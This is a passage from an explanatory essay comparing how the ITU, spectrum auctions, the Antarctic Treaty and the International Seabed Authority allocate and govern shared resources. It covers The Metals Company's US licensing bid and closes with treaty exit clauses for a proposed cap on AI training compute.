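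The ITU responded in 2019 with Resolution 170, a special procedure that helps states with no system in those bands obtain a better position. In July 2025 Angola, on behalf of sixteen southern African states, asked the board to allow eight filings under this procedure (ITU 2025). Together the sixteen countries might have enough demand to use a satellite's full capacity, which none of them could do alone.

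### Coase's argument for selling spectrum

A government can license spectrum within its borders however it likes. In the 1950s the FCC gave away broadcasting licences, choosing among applicants after hearings on who would best serve the public interest. The economist Ronald Coase attacked this practice in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959).

American courts and officials had justified government control on the grounds that there was not enough spectrum for everyone who wanted it. Coase replied that there is not enough land or steel either, and that people buy and sell both. In his view, early American radio was chaotic, with stations drowning each other out, because no one had property rights in frequencies. Farming would be chaotic too if anyone could plant in any field. He proposed that the government define who may transmit on what frequency, sell those rights to the highest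 bidder, and let the buyers resell them.

When Coase put his proposal to the FCC in 1959, a commissioner asked whether it was all a big joke. Coase also made a point that applies to every allocation rule in this field. If someone discovers a cave, the law has to decide whether it belongs to the discoverer, the owner of the entrance, or the owner of the land above. But whether the cave is used to store bank records or grow mushrooms depends on who will pay most for it, since the legal owner can sell. If trading is easy, the first allocation mostly decides who gets the money.

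The alternatives to selling spectrum worked poorly. Hearings could take years, so in the 1980s the FCC began to award mobile-phone licences by lottery and received nearly 400,000 applications. In 1989 a group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to a phone company for $41 million. Tonga's sixteen filings for orbital slots were a similar attempt to obtain rights to a shared resource and profit by passing them on to others.

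### How the auctions work

Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993. In July 1994 the FCC sold ten national paging licences for $617 million in five days. It used the simultaneous multiple-round auction, a format designed by several economists, including Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, who later shared a Nobel prize for their auction research.

The FCC uses the simultaneous auction because a licence is often worth more to a company that also holds another. A phone company may want New York and Philadelphia together. If the FCC sold New York first, the company would have to bid without knowing what Philadelphia would cost. Instead, the FCC offers all the licences at once and takes bids in rounds. After each round it publishes the highest bid on every licence and sets a slightly higher minimum for the next. A company that finds New York too expensive can switch to Boston. Bidding stays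 open on all the licences until a round passes with no new bids.

Bidders would prefer to wait and watch, so the FCC requires them to stay active. Each licence counts for a number of units, and a bidder pays a deposit for the number of units it wants to be able to bid on. If the rule requires activity on 80 per cent of those units, and a bidder with 100 units bids on only 60, its eligibility falls to 75, because 60 is 80 per cent of 75. It can't get the other 25 units back.

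Bidders have found ways around the rules, such as using the amounts of their bids to send messages to rivals. In an auction that ended in 1997, US West wanted a smaller company, McLeod, to stop bidding on Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. It outbid McLeod in two Iowa cities with sums that ended in 378. McLeod understood the message and stopped bidding on Rochester. The FCC later made bidders choose from set amounts.

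The AWS-3 auction of 1,614 mobile broadband licences drew winning bids of $44.9 billion over 341 rounds, from November 2014 to January 2015. AT&T, Verizon and two companies in which the satellite-television firm Dish held most of the financial interest accounted for more than 90 per cent of that total. The two Dish-backed companies claimed $3.3 billion in small-business discounts, which the FCC refused because Dish in effect controlled both companies.

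An earlier attempt to help small firms went worse. In 1996 the FCC set licences aside for them and let them pay in instalments. NextWave bid about $4.7 billion, paid a tenth of it up front and went bankrupt. The FCC tried to take the licences back and resell them, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2003. By then, much of the spectrum had gone unused for about seven years.

### The three rules compared

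| | Queue | Reserved share | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A filing counts from the day it arrives, but coordination can take years | No wait for a position, but many positions stay empty | Weeks or months, once a government has defined the licences |
| Hoarding | Cheap for seven to nine years | Possible for ever | Expensive, unless the bidder can pay later |
| Latecomers | Behind everyone who filed earlier | Protected, if they can afford to use their share | Can buy in, if they can outbid established firms |
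| Revenue | Fees that cover costs | None, unless a state leases its share | Billions, for the government that holds the sale |

A queue suits a resource that nobody owns because it doesn't need a seller, and it suits a new technology because nobody has to know in advance what the resource is worth. But it rewards early filing more than early use, and milestones only partly correct that. A regulator can reduce the advantage of filing first without giving up the queue. The FCC groups satellite applicants into processing rounds, and those that apply before the cut-off share the spectrum on equal terms, much as the abandoned Antarctic mining convention would have treated applicants for the same block. The latest cut-off was 6 July 2026. However, the FCC let SpaceX and Amazon go ahead before the round opened, on condition that they joined it later, according to Ex Terra's *FCC Opens Third Spectrum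 Processing Round for Satellite Broadband Operators* (2026).

Of queues, reserved shares and auctions, only reserved shares guarantee latecomers anything. Their record is disappointing, mainly because a country that can't afford a satellite gains little from an orbital position. Reserved shares would be worth more if their holders could lease them freely to someone with a satellite, roughly as Tonga did with positions it got through the queue.

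Auctions are the best of the three methods at discouraging hoarding, because a company that has paid billions for a licence usually wants to use it. But they favour rich firms, and they need an owner that others recognise. The state is that owner for spectrum inside a country, but orbits have no recognised owner, and a sale by any one government would look much like appropriation.

The United States came close to selling an orbital position in January 1996, when the FCC auctioned the right to broadcast television to Americans from 110° West. The country held that position free of charge under the ITU's 1983 plan. The phone company MCI paid the US Treasury $682.5 million for the right. In 2000 Congress barred the FCC from auctioning orbital positions or spectrum for international satellite services. Satellite companies had feared that other governments would hold similar auctions, and that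 a global operator would have to buy the same frequencies again in every country it served.

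## Who makes the rules, and how powerful states shape them

The US Congress could bar the FCC from auctioning orbital positions because Congress writes the FCC's rules. No legislature has that power over Antarctica, the seabed, the radio spectrum or outer space, so governments have to agree on the rules. The regimes differ in which governments can vote and how many it takes to block a decision.

### Earning a vote in Antarctica

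Any member of the United Nations can join the Antarctic Treaty, but joining does not bring a vote. Only 29 of the treaty's 58 parties, called consultative parties, make the decisions. The other 29 may attend the meetings. According to *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026), a party that wants a vote must do substantial scientific research in Antarctica, such as running a station or sending an expedition, and must have joined the environmental protocol that bans mining. Every existing consultative party must then accept it, or at least not object. The twelve original signatories have their votes automatically.

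Polar research is expensive. Britain's Halley VI station, which opened in 2013, cost about £26 million to build. A body that gave votes on AI only to states with large computing clusters would set a similar but harsher test, because a newcomer would first have to buy the resource the body was meant to share out.

In 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that Antarctica belonged to the international community. Malaysia then led a campaign against the Antarctic Treaty's voting members, which were negotiating over minerals in private and which many developing countries saw as a club of rich states. The voting members gave votes to Brazil and India in 1983 and to China and Uruguay in 1985, so some of the most important developing countries had a stake in the system. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 and still has no vote.

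The last state to gain a vote was the Czech Republic, in 2014. Belarus applied in 2019 and Canada in 2021. Belarus had little chance after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with Belarusian support, because Ukraine is a consultative party and so has a vote. Russia and China questioned whether Canada did enough research. Ferrada describes how the two bids became linked, so that opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely. In 2024 the parties' official report cited "current political circumstances" as a reason for not accepting Belarus. The parties had never cited politics so openly before. Shibata (2024), a lawyer who attends the meetings, thinks such wording matters as a precedent because all the consultative parties agree to it.

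At the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, the parties considered Canada, Belarus and Türkiye but admitted none. A request from Colombia was not ready for a decision. According to the Odessa Journal, India has argued that all the applicants deserve a vote and that either all or none should get one. The head of Ukraine's delegation compared that approach to the tactics of terrorist regimes.

Russia's objection to giving Canada a vote has some basis, since Canada has no Antarctic station and no fully developed national programme. But the Netherlands got its vote in 1990 while working from a Polish station rather than its own. The research test may once have decided which states got a vote, but passing it now mostly just allows a state to apply.

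### Closed meetings

The rules of the consultative meetings require the opening plenary session to be public. In practice, the hosts usually admit outsiders only to the opening ceremony, which lasts about half an hour, and close the remaining two hours or so. *The Ice Curtain* (2025), an investigation by the South African news site Daily Maverick, found no record of the two-thirds vote required to close the session. The official minutes also tend to refer to objectors as "some parties".

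For example, the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that an overwhelming majority at the Hiroshima meeting supported special protection for the emperor penguin, but it did not name the states that blocked it. Readers had to learn from commentary, such as the Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg*, that China and Russia were opposed. A government suffers much less political damage for blocking a popular measure when it isn't named.

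Defenders of closed meetings usually argue that delegates negotiate more frankly in private. Claire Christian, who heads the one conservation group that regularly attends, accepts that closed doors can help. Press, who once ran Australia's Antarctic programme, and McGee still recommend more media access in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (2026). Frank negotiation is a reason to close the bargaining sessions, but a poor reason to omit who objected from the minutes months later.

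Antarctic Treaty meetings became slightly less secretive in 2026. *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reports that the Netherlands, Australia and South Korea had proposed reforms the year before, and that the minutes of the Hiroshima meeting came out less than a month after it ended, possibly the fastest publication yet. But the parties agreed no new rules on access. Japan had also turned down a request from Kobe University's polar law centre to observe part of the opening session, according to Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026).

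### The seabed Council and its chambers

By July 2026, 172 states had an equal vote in the ISA's Assembly, but the 36-member Council makes most decisions about mining. Under the 1994 Agreement, as reproduced by the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, the Assembly can only accept the Council's recommendation or send it back on any matter within the Council's powers. In 2024 Chile asked the Assembly to work on a general policy for protecting the marine environment. Opponents replied that this was the Council's business, and Chile withdrew the proposal even though it believed most states were in favour.

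The Assembly of the International Seabed Authority elects the Council in five groups. The Authority's *Election to Fill Vacancies in the Council* (2026) lists the members of each group.

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Members in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Large consumers or importers of the metals | China, Italy, Japan, Russia |
| B | 4 | The largest investors in seabed mining | France, Germany, India, South Korea |
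| C | 4 | Major exporters of the same metals | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa |
| D | 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked countries | Bangladesh, Brazil, Jamaica, Lesotho, Nauru, Uganda |
| E | 18 | States chosen to balance the regions | Fourteen developing states, plus Norway, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom |

Groups A, B and C each form a voting chamber, and the developing states in groups D and E together form a fourth. If members do not reach consensus on a question of substance, a decision normally needs two-thirds of the votes, and it fails if a majority of any one chamber opposes it.

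If all 36 members vote, it would take thirteen opponents to block a decision without chambers. With chambers, three of the four members of Group A, the large importers, can block it, as can three members of Group B or Group C. The developing states' chamber had twenty members in 2026, so eleven of them could block. The chambers therefore reduced the number of votes needed to block by ten for large importers and by two for developing states.

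Refusing an application that the Legal and Technical Commission has recommended is harder still, because it takes a two-thirds vote of the Council that includes a majority in every chamber. Two members of Group A can block this, so China and Russia could together secure a contract that the other 34 members wanted to refuse.

The mining regulations need consensus, so neither formula applies and any one of the 36 members can hold them up. Companies have therefore been able to get exploration contracts fairly easily, but so far they have been unable to get the rules they need to start mining.

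### The seat kept for the United States

The 1982 version of UNCLOS reserved a place in Group A for the largest consumer of the seabed metals, which today would be China. The 1994 Agreement instead reserves the place for the state that had the world's largest economy on 16 November 1994, the day UNCLOS came into force, if that state wishes to be represented there. That will always be the United States, however much China's economy grows. Russia has a similar guarantee as the largest economy in eastern Europe.

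The United States has never joined, so other states fill the seat. In July 2026 the Assembly re-elected Italy to Group A for 2027 to 2030. According to a footnote to the decision (International Seabed Authority, 2026), Italy would give up its place if the United States became a member.

The empty seat is almost no burden on the other members. The changes to how the ISA makes decisions were a larger concession. Under the 1982 text, a three-quarters majority could settle many of the Council's most important questions, and no group had a veto. A later review conference could also have changed the mining system by a three-quarters vote, binding even states that voted against the change. American negotiators objected strongly to rules that let the United States be outvoted in these ways. The 1994 Agreement introduced the chambers and removed the conference's power to change the system this way.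 Both changes still shape the regime, although they were largely meant for the United States, which stayed outside.

### Companies that arrive through small states

Companies, as well as states, can distort a voting system. The Metals Company, the Canadian firm that owns Nauru's contractor, also bought Tonga's contractor, Tonga Offshore Mining, in 2020. It therefore controls about 30 per cent of the reserved seabed that developing states have taken up.

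The ISA's limit on how much seabed each state may sponsor didn't prevent this, because the limit doesn't apply to the reserved areas and a company can have two sponsors.

The ISA might have caught the arrangement through its rule that a country whose nationals effectively control an applicant must sponsor it too. Canada has sponsored neither contractor. Effective control could mean economic control, which depends on who owns and directs the company, or only that the company is registered in the sponsoring state and subject to its law. In practice, the ISA has mostly accepted the looser, legal meaning. In a 2011 opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the court for the Area, warned about the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience". Fifteen years later, the Council was still discussing effective control, along with rules against monopolies, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's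 *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The Netherlands wanted a standard in place before the Council considered any application to mine.

Nauru can reasonably answer that a country its size could never have financed a survey of the Pacific floor, and that without a foreign partner its share would have stayed unused, like most of the orbital positions that the ITU reserves for poor countries. The partnership gives Nauru some income and some say, but it also gives the partner access to the ISA. When Nauru invoked the two-year rule in 2021, the ISA's African members warned that the move was likely to weaken the common-heritage regime. Roland Holst, in *Exploiting the deep seabed for the benefit of humankind*, argues that a single sponsoring state, by passing on a contractor's priorities, had put the whole organisation under pressure. She thinks critics were mostly wrong to blame Nauru, because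 the regime itself encourages people to equate mining royalties with the benefit of humankind.

Both states that sponsor The Metals Company sat on the Council in 2026, and the Assembly has elected both to stay on, Nauru under its new name, Naoero. But they haven't obtained mining regulations or a mining licence, and forty-six countries now want a moratorium or a pause. The regulations need consensus, so the two sponsors cannot push them through if even one other member objects. The company needed only a willing sponsor to gain control of part of the reserved seabed, but it has not gained control of the rules.

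### One vote each at the ITU, and none in space

The ITU gives each of its 194 member states one vote. Conferences held every three or four years revise the Radio Regulations, the treaty that governs spectrum, and can decide by simple majority. They rarely vote, because a state that dislikes a result can sign with a reservation. The equal vote still mattered in the 1980s, when developing countries used their numbers to press for the plan that gives every member a geostationary position.

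Equal votes can also frustrate the strongest operators. Before the 2023 conference, American companies wanted to revisit the power limits that keep low-orbit constellations from interfering with geostationary satellites. Many other countries have geostationary operators to protect. The conference allowed technical studies but ruled out any change to the rules at the next conference, in 2027. In April 2025 the FCC began its own review of the limits.

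Much of the ITU's work happens between conferences, though, and depends on engineers rather than votes. The ITU publishes new satellite filings every two weeks. A government that thinks a proposed low-orbit constellation will interfere with its systems generally has four months to respond, and the ITU treats any government that misses the deadline as unaffected. The United States, France or China can put a team of specialists on each filing, with help from their satellite companies. In a small ministry, one official may handle satellites alongside broadcasting and mobile phones. Such a state has the same vote as the United States but may lose its chance to object because it lacks the staff to review filings in time.

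Small states have something operators want, the right to file with the ITU. Rwanda filed for about 327,000 satellites in 2021 in connection with a start-up, E-Space, much as Tonga has filed for SpaceX. Such filings give the company a second regulator to choose from and the state a client. The arrangement resembles state sponsorship of seabed mining, except that the ITU doesn't ask who controls the operator.

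The UN space committee is drafting only non-binding principles for mining and building in outer space, so it holds no vote worth trying to control. Binding rules come from the countries that license companies, mainly the United States. Other governments can file comments when the FCC considers a satellite constellation, but the FCC decides under American law, and American courts review its decisions. Similarly, the United States and seven partners settled the text of the Artemis Accords before the other signatories joined.

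### Participation and its price

Defenders of concessions to powerful states can point to the Moon Agreement, which has no practical effect on lunar mining because the leading space powers stayed out. UNCLOS was heading for the same result. When it reached the sixty ratifications it needed to enter into force, in November 1993, Iceland was almost the only industrialised Western country that had ratified it. Germany joined within three months of the 1994 Agreement, and Japan, France, China, the United Kingdom and Russia followed by 1997. Some countries that had accepted the original terms also welcomed the change. Mexico, the third state to ratify, expressed its satisfaction in the UN General Assembly debate.

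*The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea at Forty* (2024), a brief from the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, is harsher. It describes the seabed regime as a "convention for the rich" in which developing countries have little real influence on decisions. The brief is right about the economic terms, which the industrial states rewrote in their own favour, but less convincing about decisions since then. The ISA missed its own 2020 target for finishing the mining regulations, which it probably would have met if rich states and mining companies ran it. Many of the governments that want to mine are also developing ones, including China and India, so the Council no longer divides simply between rich and poor.

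The concessions brought in most industrial states but not the United States, even though negotiators had made the most specific one for it. The gain in membership made the concessions worthwhile, but making them permanent was a mistake. The negotiators could have let the chambers expire after twenty years, or made the reserved seat conditional on joining by a certain date, and most of the new members might still have joined.

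The consensus rule limited capture most effectively but also caused the worst deadlock. It kept a company and its two sponsors from rushing the seabed rules, but it also led to more than a decade of drafting. In Antarctica, it has stopped any bloc from packing the meeting with allies, and it has also kept out every applicant for twelve years. Weak and strong states have the same veto, but weak states are easier to persuade or pay, so consensus probably protects strong states better over time.

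The ITU has had less deadlock because it seldom needs its members to agree on a particular allocation. Members vote on general rules, officials apply them to each filing, and a board of twelve elected members hears disputes. A state that loses the argument can enter a reservation and remain a member. Capture instead happens in the paperwork, through enormous filings and notices that go unread. Paying for engineers would reduce that problem and cost far less than rewriting a treaty. The southern African states that pooled their satellite filings in 2025 have already begun to share the work.

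## What happens when a state evades the rules or leaves

A state that loses an argument at the ITU can enter a reservation or break the rule. None of the four regimes has a police force, so each relies on the rule-breaker needing something from the other members, such as protection from interference or buyers for its metal.

### Inspections, judges and cancelled filings

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gives every consultative party the right to send observers to any station on the continent at any time, and the host can't refuse. American observers visited Soviet stations in 1964, more than twenty years before either country let the other inspect its missile bases.

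Inspectors under the Antarctic Treaty can only report what they find, and a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every state involved agrees. For disputes over mining, the treaty's 1991 protocol lets one party take another to an arbitral tribunal or the court without its further consent if a year of consultations fails.

Fishing rules are harder to enforce because the accused state may have a veto. In January 2020 a New Zealand air patrol photographed a Russian-flagged ship, the *Palmer*, in part of the Ross Sea that CCAMLR had closed to fishing. New Zealand asked the commission to add the ship to its list of illegal fishing vessels. Russia disputed the evidence, and since listing requires consensus, its objection kept the ship off the list.

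The seabed regime has a court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, and every state that joins UNCLOS accepts its authority over disputes about the Area. The ISA can fine a contractor, and can suspend or end its contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations, but it must usually let the contractor go to the Chamber before carrying out the penalty. Courts in member states must enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest court. The ISA can also suspend a state's membership rights if the Chamber finds that it has grossly and persistently broken the seabed rules. These powers don't extend to states outside UNCLOS.

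The ITU cannot fine or expel anyone. Its main sanction is to stop recognising a filing. The satellites keep working, but other states no longer have to protect them from interference. This can deter an operator with paying customers, but not a state that wants to jam other countries' satellites. In 2024 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board concluded that signals from Russian territory were disrupting European satellites. It asked Russia to stop, but could do little more. That year the board also sided with Iran, which had complained that SpaceX's Starlink network was operating there without a licence, and asked the United States and Norway to act. Starlink terminals were still working in Iran in 2025.

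The Outer Space Treaty offers even less recourse. A state can request consultations or, after giving reasonable notice, visit another state's base on the Moon. Under a separate 1972 convention, it can claim compensation for damage. Canada did so after a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over its northern territories in 1978. It asked for six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid three million. If negotiations over such a claim fail, a commission can decide the amount, but its award is binding only if both states have agreed that it will be. A state that finds its preferred orbit full cannot claim compensation, because it has not suffered this kind of damage.

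### An American licence for the international seabed

The United States has its own law on seabed mining, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. Congress intended it to apply only until a treaty took over, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The United States never joined the treaty, so the act remained in force. It authorises the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American citizens and companies to explore and mine for nodules outside any country's waters.

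In March 2025, while the ISA's Council was meeting in Kingston, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply under this law. The Canadian firm already controlled the ISA contractors sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, responded that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

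President Trump sided with the company four weeks later. His *Executive Order 14285* (2025) directed officials to speed up licences for seabed mining beyond national jurisdiction, partly to counter China's influence over seabed minerals. It also requested a report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible. The 1980 act had included something similar, a tax of 0.75 per cent of the metals' value, meant for a fund to share revenue under a future treaty. The tax lapsed in 1990, before anyone had mined.

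NOAA then shortened its procedure. Its old rules required a company to obtain an exploration licence before applying for a mining permit. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), a rule that took effect on 21 January, allows a company to apply for both together. Critics had objected that exploration provides the data on what mining might damage, so approving both at once means judging the harm without that data. NOAA answered that decades of earlier surveys provide a baseline, and that it must still prepare an environmental impact statement before issuing any licence or permit. It had received 24,441 comments, nearly all opposed. Most were copies of a few campaign letters, but the individual submissions were also mostly opposed, by 1,477 to 203.

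The American system allocates sites much as the ISA does, to the first qualified applicant. It has no reserved areas for developing countries.

The Metals Company applied for two exploration licences in July 2025. On 19 March 2026 NOAA received an amended application that replaced one of those applications with a combined request to explore and mine the same area of the Clarion–Clipperton Zone. In August NOAA declared the combined application fully compliant with its information requirements and scheduled an online public hearing for 13 October.

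On 30 September the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi and the Center for Biological Diversity sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from the company. They argue that NOAA broke the 1980 act because it withheld from the public the application materials, including studies of the environmental effects. The case doesn't address whether the United States may license mining in the Area. If the groups win, NOAA might only have to publish the documents and repeat a step.

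On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on the licence and permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13 per cent that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA had not announced a decision by 5 December.

### The ISA's response

The ISA has no power over NOAA or the American subsidiary, but it has contracts with the company's two other subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining. In July 2025 the Council left those contracts in place and ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. According to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026*, the two subsidiaries were a large part of the reason for it. A company spokesperson told the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2025) that both were in full compliance.

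The two subsidiaries took the ISA to the Seabed Disputes Chamber and asked the Chamber to halt the inquiry. It refused on 18 July 2026 (Greenpeace Canada, 2026). The orders leave the merits of both claims open, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2026).

Two days later the Council extended the Nauru contract, which was about to expire, by five years on the recommendation of its Legal and Technical Commission (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Council found the company had met all the criteria for renewal, and that some Council members criticised the decision. Governments stressed that the extension was "not a sign of approval", according to Oceanographic's *Deep sea mining*, and many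 told the Council that the inquiry was a separate procedure.

The distinction is legally sound, because the criteria for an extension concern the contractor's exploration work. But the company also benefits from keeping its subsidiaries separate. The American subsidiary applies for the permit and holds no ISA contract, while the subsidiaries with ISA contracts can say they haven't applied for a permit. The ISA would have to prove that they are helping the American one mine outside the system. Greenpeace International points to some evidence of a link: Nauru Ocean Resources is to pay Nauru's government if the American subsidiary mines.

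### Does the common heritage rule bind a non-member?

The American position, as stated in NOAA's rule, is that the ISA regulates seabed mining for parties to UNCLOS, while NOAA regulates American companies because the United States is not a party. This position rests on the general principle that a treaty binds only those who join it. For a state outside UNCLOS, the older law of the high seas applies. A 1958 convention, which the United States did join, lists navigation, fishing, laying cables and flying over the sea among the freedoms of the high seas, and its wording leaves room for others. On this view, mining is another such freedom, and a company owns the nodules it lifts just as a crew owns the fish it catches.

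American practice gives this argument some support. When the United States issued its exploration licences in 1984, several allies, including Britain, West Germany, France and Japan, had similar laws and agreed with it to respect one another's sites.

Most lawyers disagree and hold that the common heritage principle has become customary law, and so binds the United States too. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed and its resources the common heritage of mankind by 108 votes to none, and the United States voted in favour. The 1980 act records that vote, adding that the United States expected a later treaty to define the principle. Most states now belong to the ISA, including every ally from the old licensing arrangement, and nobody has mined commercially outside its system. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement and was a provisional member of the ISA until 1998.

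A state can escape a customary rule if it objected persistently while the rule was forming. The United States objected, but mainly to terms that the 1994 Agreement later removed.

Customary law provides a stronger argument against owning the seabed than for the ISA's authority. Almost every state accepts that nobody can claim the seabed, and the 1980 act also disclaims sovereignty over it. It is much harder to show that custom obliges a non-member to apply to the ISA, pay its fees and accept its Council's decisions. The American report on benefit sharing could matter here. *Concurrent Regimes for the Concept of “Common Heritage” in Seabed Mining*, an article published by the US Naval War College, describes the dispute as a contest over what common heritage means and which institutions should implement it, in which the United States can offer its own safeguards and way of sharing the proceeds.

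The freedom of the high seas also gives the company no exclusive right to a site, which is the problem the White House's advisers identified in 1965. An American mining licence excludes only other Americans and citizens of countries that have agreed to honour it. If the American argument is right, a Chinese ship could lawfully dredge the same site.

No court is likely to settle the question directly, because the United States accepts neither the Seabed Disputes Chamber nor the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In July 2026, the ISA's members discussed whether to ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside UNCLOS. Such an opinion would be aimed more at The Metals Company's partners than at Washington. UNCLOS members may not recognise title to minerals recovered outside the ISA's system, and they must take reasonable care that their own companies obey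 the rules. The Metals Company's mining ship belongs to Allseas, a Swiss-based group, and a Japanese smelter has processed the company's test nodules. Switzerland and Japan are both ISA members. According to the Naval War College article, members still have limited room to cooperate lawfully on processing and other supporting work, so this pressure might be weaker than it looks.

### What a miner gains by leaving

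A company might risk leaving the ISA to start mining sooner and avoid the levy. Suppose a mine would be worth V on the day it opens. A company that stays waits T years for the rules, then pays a share t of the mine's value as a levy. At an annual discount rate of r, staying is worth (1−t)V/(1+r)^T today. A company that leaves starts at once and pays no levy, but it gets nothing if buyers, insurers or courts reject its title to the metal. If the chance of that is p, leaving is worth (1−p)V, which is more than staying is worth when p is less than 1 − (1−t)/(1+r)^T.

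A 10 per cent levy would reduce the value of a $1 billion mine to $900 million, and a ten-year wait would reduce that to about $417 million at a discount rate of 8 per cent. Leaving would then pay unless the chance of rejection exceeded about 58 per cent. The table gives this threshold for other delays, with and without the levy.

| Years of delay | Threshold with a 10% levy | Threshold with no levy |
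|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 14% |
| 5 | 39% | 32% |
| 10 | 58% | 54% |
| 20 | 81% | 79% |

The inputs are invented, but delay matters far more than the levy for most plausible values. In the ten-year case, abolishing the levy lowers the threshold by only four points, while finishing the rules in five years lowers it by nineteen. Companies that have stayed in the system also seem to be losing patience. The chair of the Legal and Technical Commission told the Council in July 2026 that many contractors were spending much less on exploration than they had planned, and that they blamed the lack of mining rules. Governments that want a moratorium can't shorten the wait without giving up their aim, so they have to rely on raising p.

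The illustration overstates the advantage of leaving in one respect, because it assumes that the company can start mining immediately. The Metals Company is still waiting for its American permit, and a mine takes time to build under any law.

The illustration also assumes that a company which leaves can never return. But the July extension lets the company fall back on the Nauru contract and wait for the ISA's rules if buyers reject its metal. Call the value of staying S. Leaving is then worth (1−p)V + pS, which is more than S for any p below 100 per cent. In the example, with a 58 per cent chance of rejection, leaving is worth about $660 million and staying $417 million. In practice, a company that came back would have lost time and money. But as long as it keeps its ISA contracts, the threat that others will reject its metal deters it much less. The inquiry in Kingston could change that,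 because losing the contracts would make leaving costly again.

It is hard to say how large p is. Duncan Currie, a lawyer who works with opponents of seabed mining, told RNZ that the company would find it very difficult to mine even with an American permit. Truthout's *World's Governments Fail to Agree to a Moratorium on Deep Sea Mining* notes that other countries and companies may decide not to deal with the company. Investors were evidently more hopeful in November, and if the US government wants the metal for its own stockpile, it could buy it, an option the executive order also asked officials to study.

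### Leaving with notice

The United States had no seabed treaty to withdraw from. Members of the regimes can usually leave on fairly short notice.

| Treaty | How a party can leave |
|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | One year's notice |
| UNCLOS | One year's notice |
| ITU constitution | One year's notice |
| CCAMLR convention | Notice by 1 January, effective on 30 June |
| Antarctic Treaty | No general right. If an amendment adopted by a review conference has not come into force after two years, a party can give two years' notice |

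Any consultative party has been able to call for a conference to review the Antarctic Treaty since 1991, but none has. A state can leave UNCLOS on one year's notice, but it remains bound by any duty it also has under customary international law, so leaving would not settle whether the common heritage principle binds it. Saudi Arabia left the Moon Agreement under a similar one-year clause.

A state that leaves a treaty can lose rights it had as a member, even if there is no penalty for leaving. Japan left the whaling convention on 30 June 2019 after failing to get the ban on commercial whaling lifted. Until then it had hunted in the Antarctic under a clause that lets members issue permits for scientific whaling. After leaving, it could no longer use the clause, so it ended the Antarctic hunt and now catches whales only in its own waters.

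Exit clauses also matter for proposals to limit AI development by treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes an agreement among NATO's members and China to cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model. It compares the exit terms of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None defines the conditions for ending the whole treaty, but most set out how a single state can leave. Several arms treaties require a departing state to cite "extraordinary events". The United States used such a clause to leave its missile-defence treaty with Russia in 2002. North Korea used one in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many parties still don't accept that it has left.

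Leaving out an exit clause doesn't solve the problem. Under the general law of treaties, a state can withdraw from a treaty without one only if every other party consents, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Finke thinks that a government with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, and if the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw earlier on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events. Finke worries most about a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. The notice period is four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, and members need to be free of the agreement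 by the time the outsider's is ready. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if there were no such outsider.

The same arithmetic could help a member that wants to defect. If the agreement caps training but not construction, a government could start building on the day it gives notice and begin training on the day its withdrawal takes effect. The other members would have four months to respond, and only if they noticed the construction, such as by tracking chips. The mining and space treaties give members a year's notice, and a rival would usually need much longer to build a mine or a large satellite constellation.

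In terms of the seabed illustration, a cap on compute is equivalent to a delay without a levy. If waiting costs an AI company 30 per cent a year, rather than the miner's 8, three years under the cap raise the threshold to about 54 per cent, the same as ten years do for the miner. An AI agreement would therefore need much stronger penalties than the seabed regime has, or a much shorter wait.

### Astronomers and the World Court

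The United States is a party to the Outer Space Treaty and is bound by it, so the dispute over satellites is about what the treaty requires. Large constellations leave bright streaks across telescope images, and their radio emissions can drown out faint signals from space. Astronomers would have to rely mainly on Article IX's vague duty to consult about harmful interference. Legal Planet's *The Dark and Quiet Skies Campaign* (2025) says that whether the treaty's provisions protect a dark sky "would make for a great exam question".

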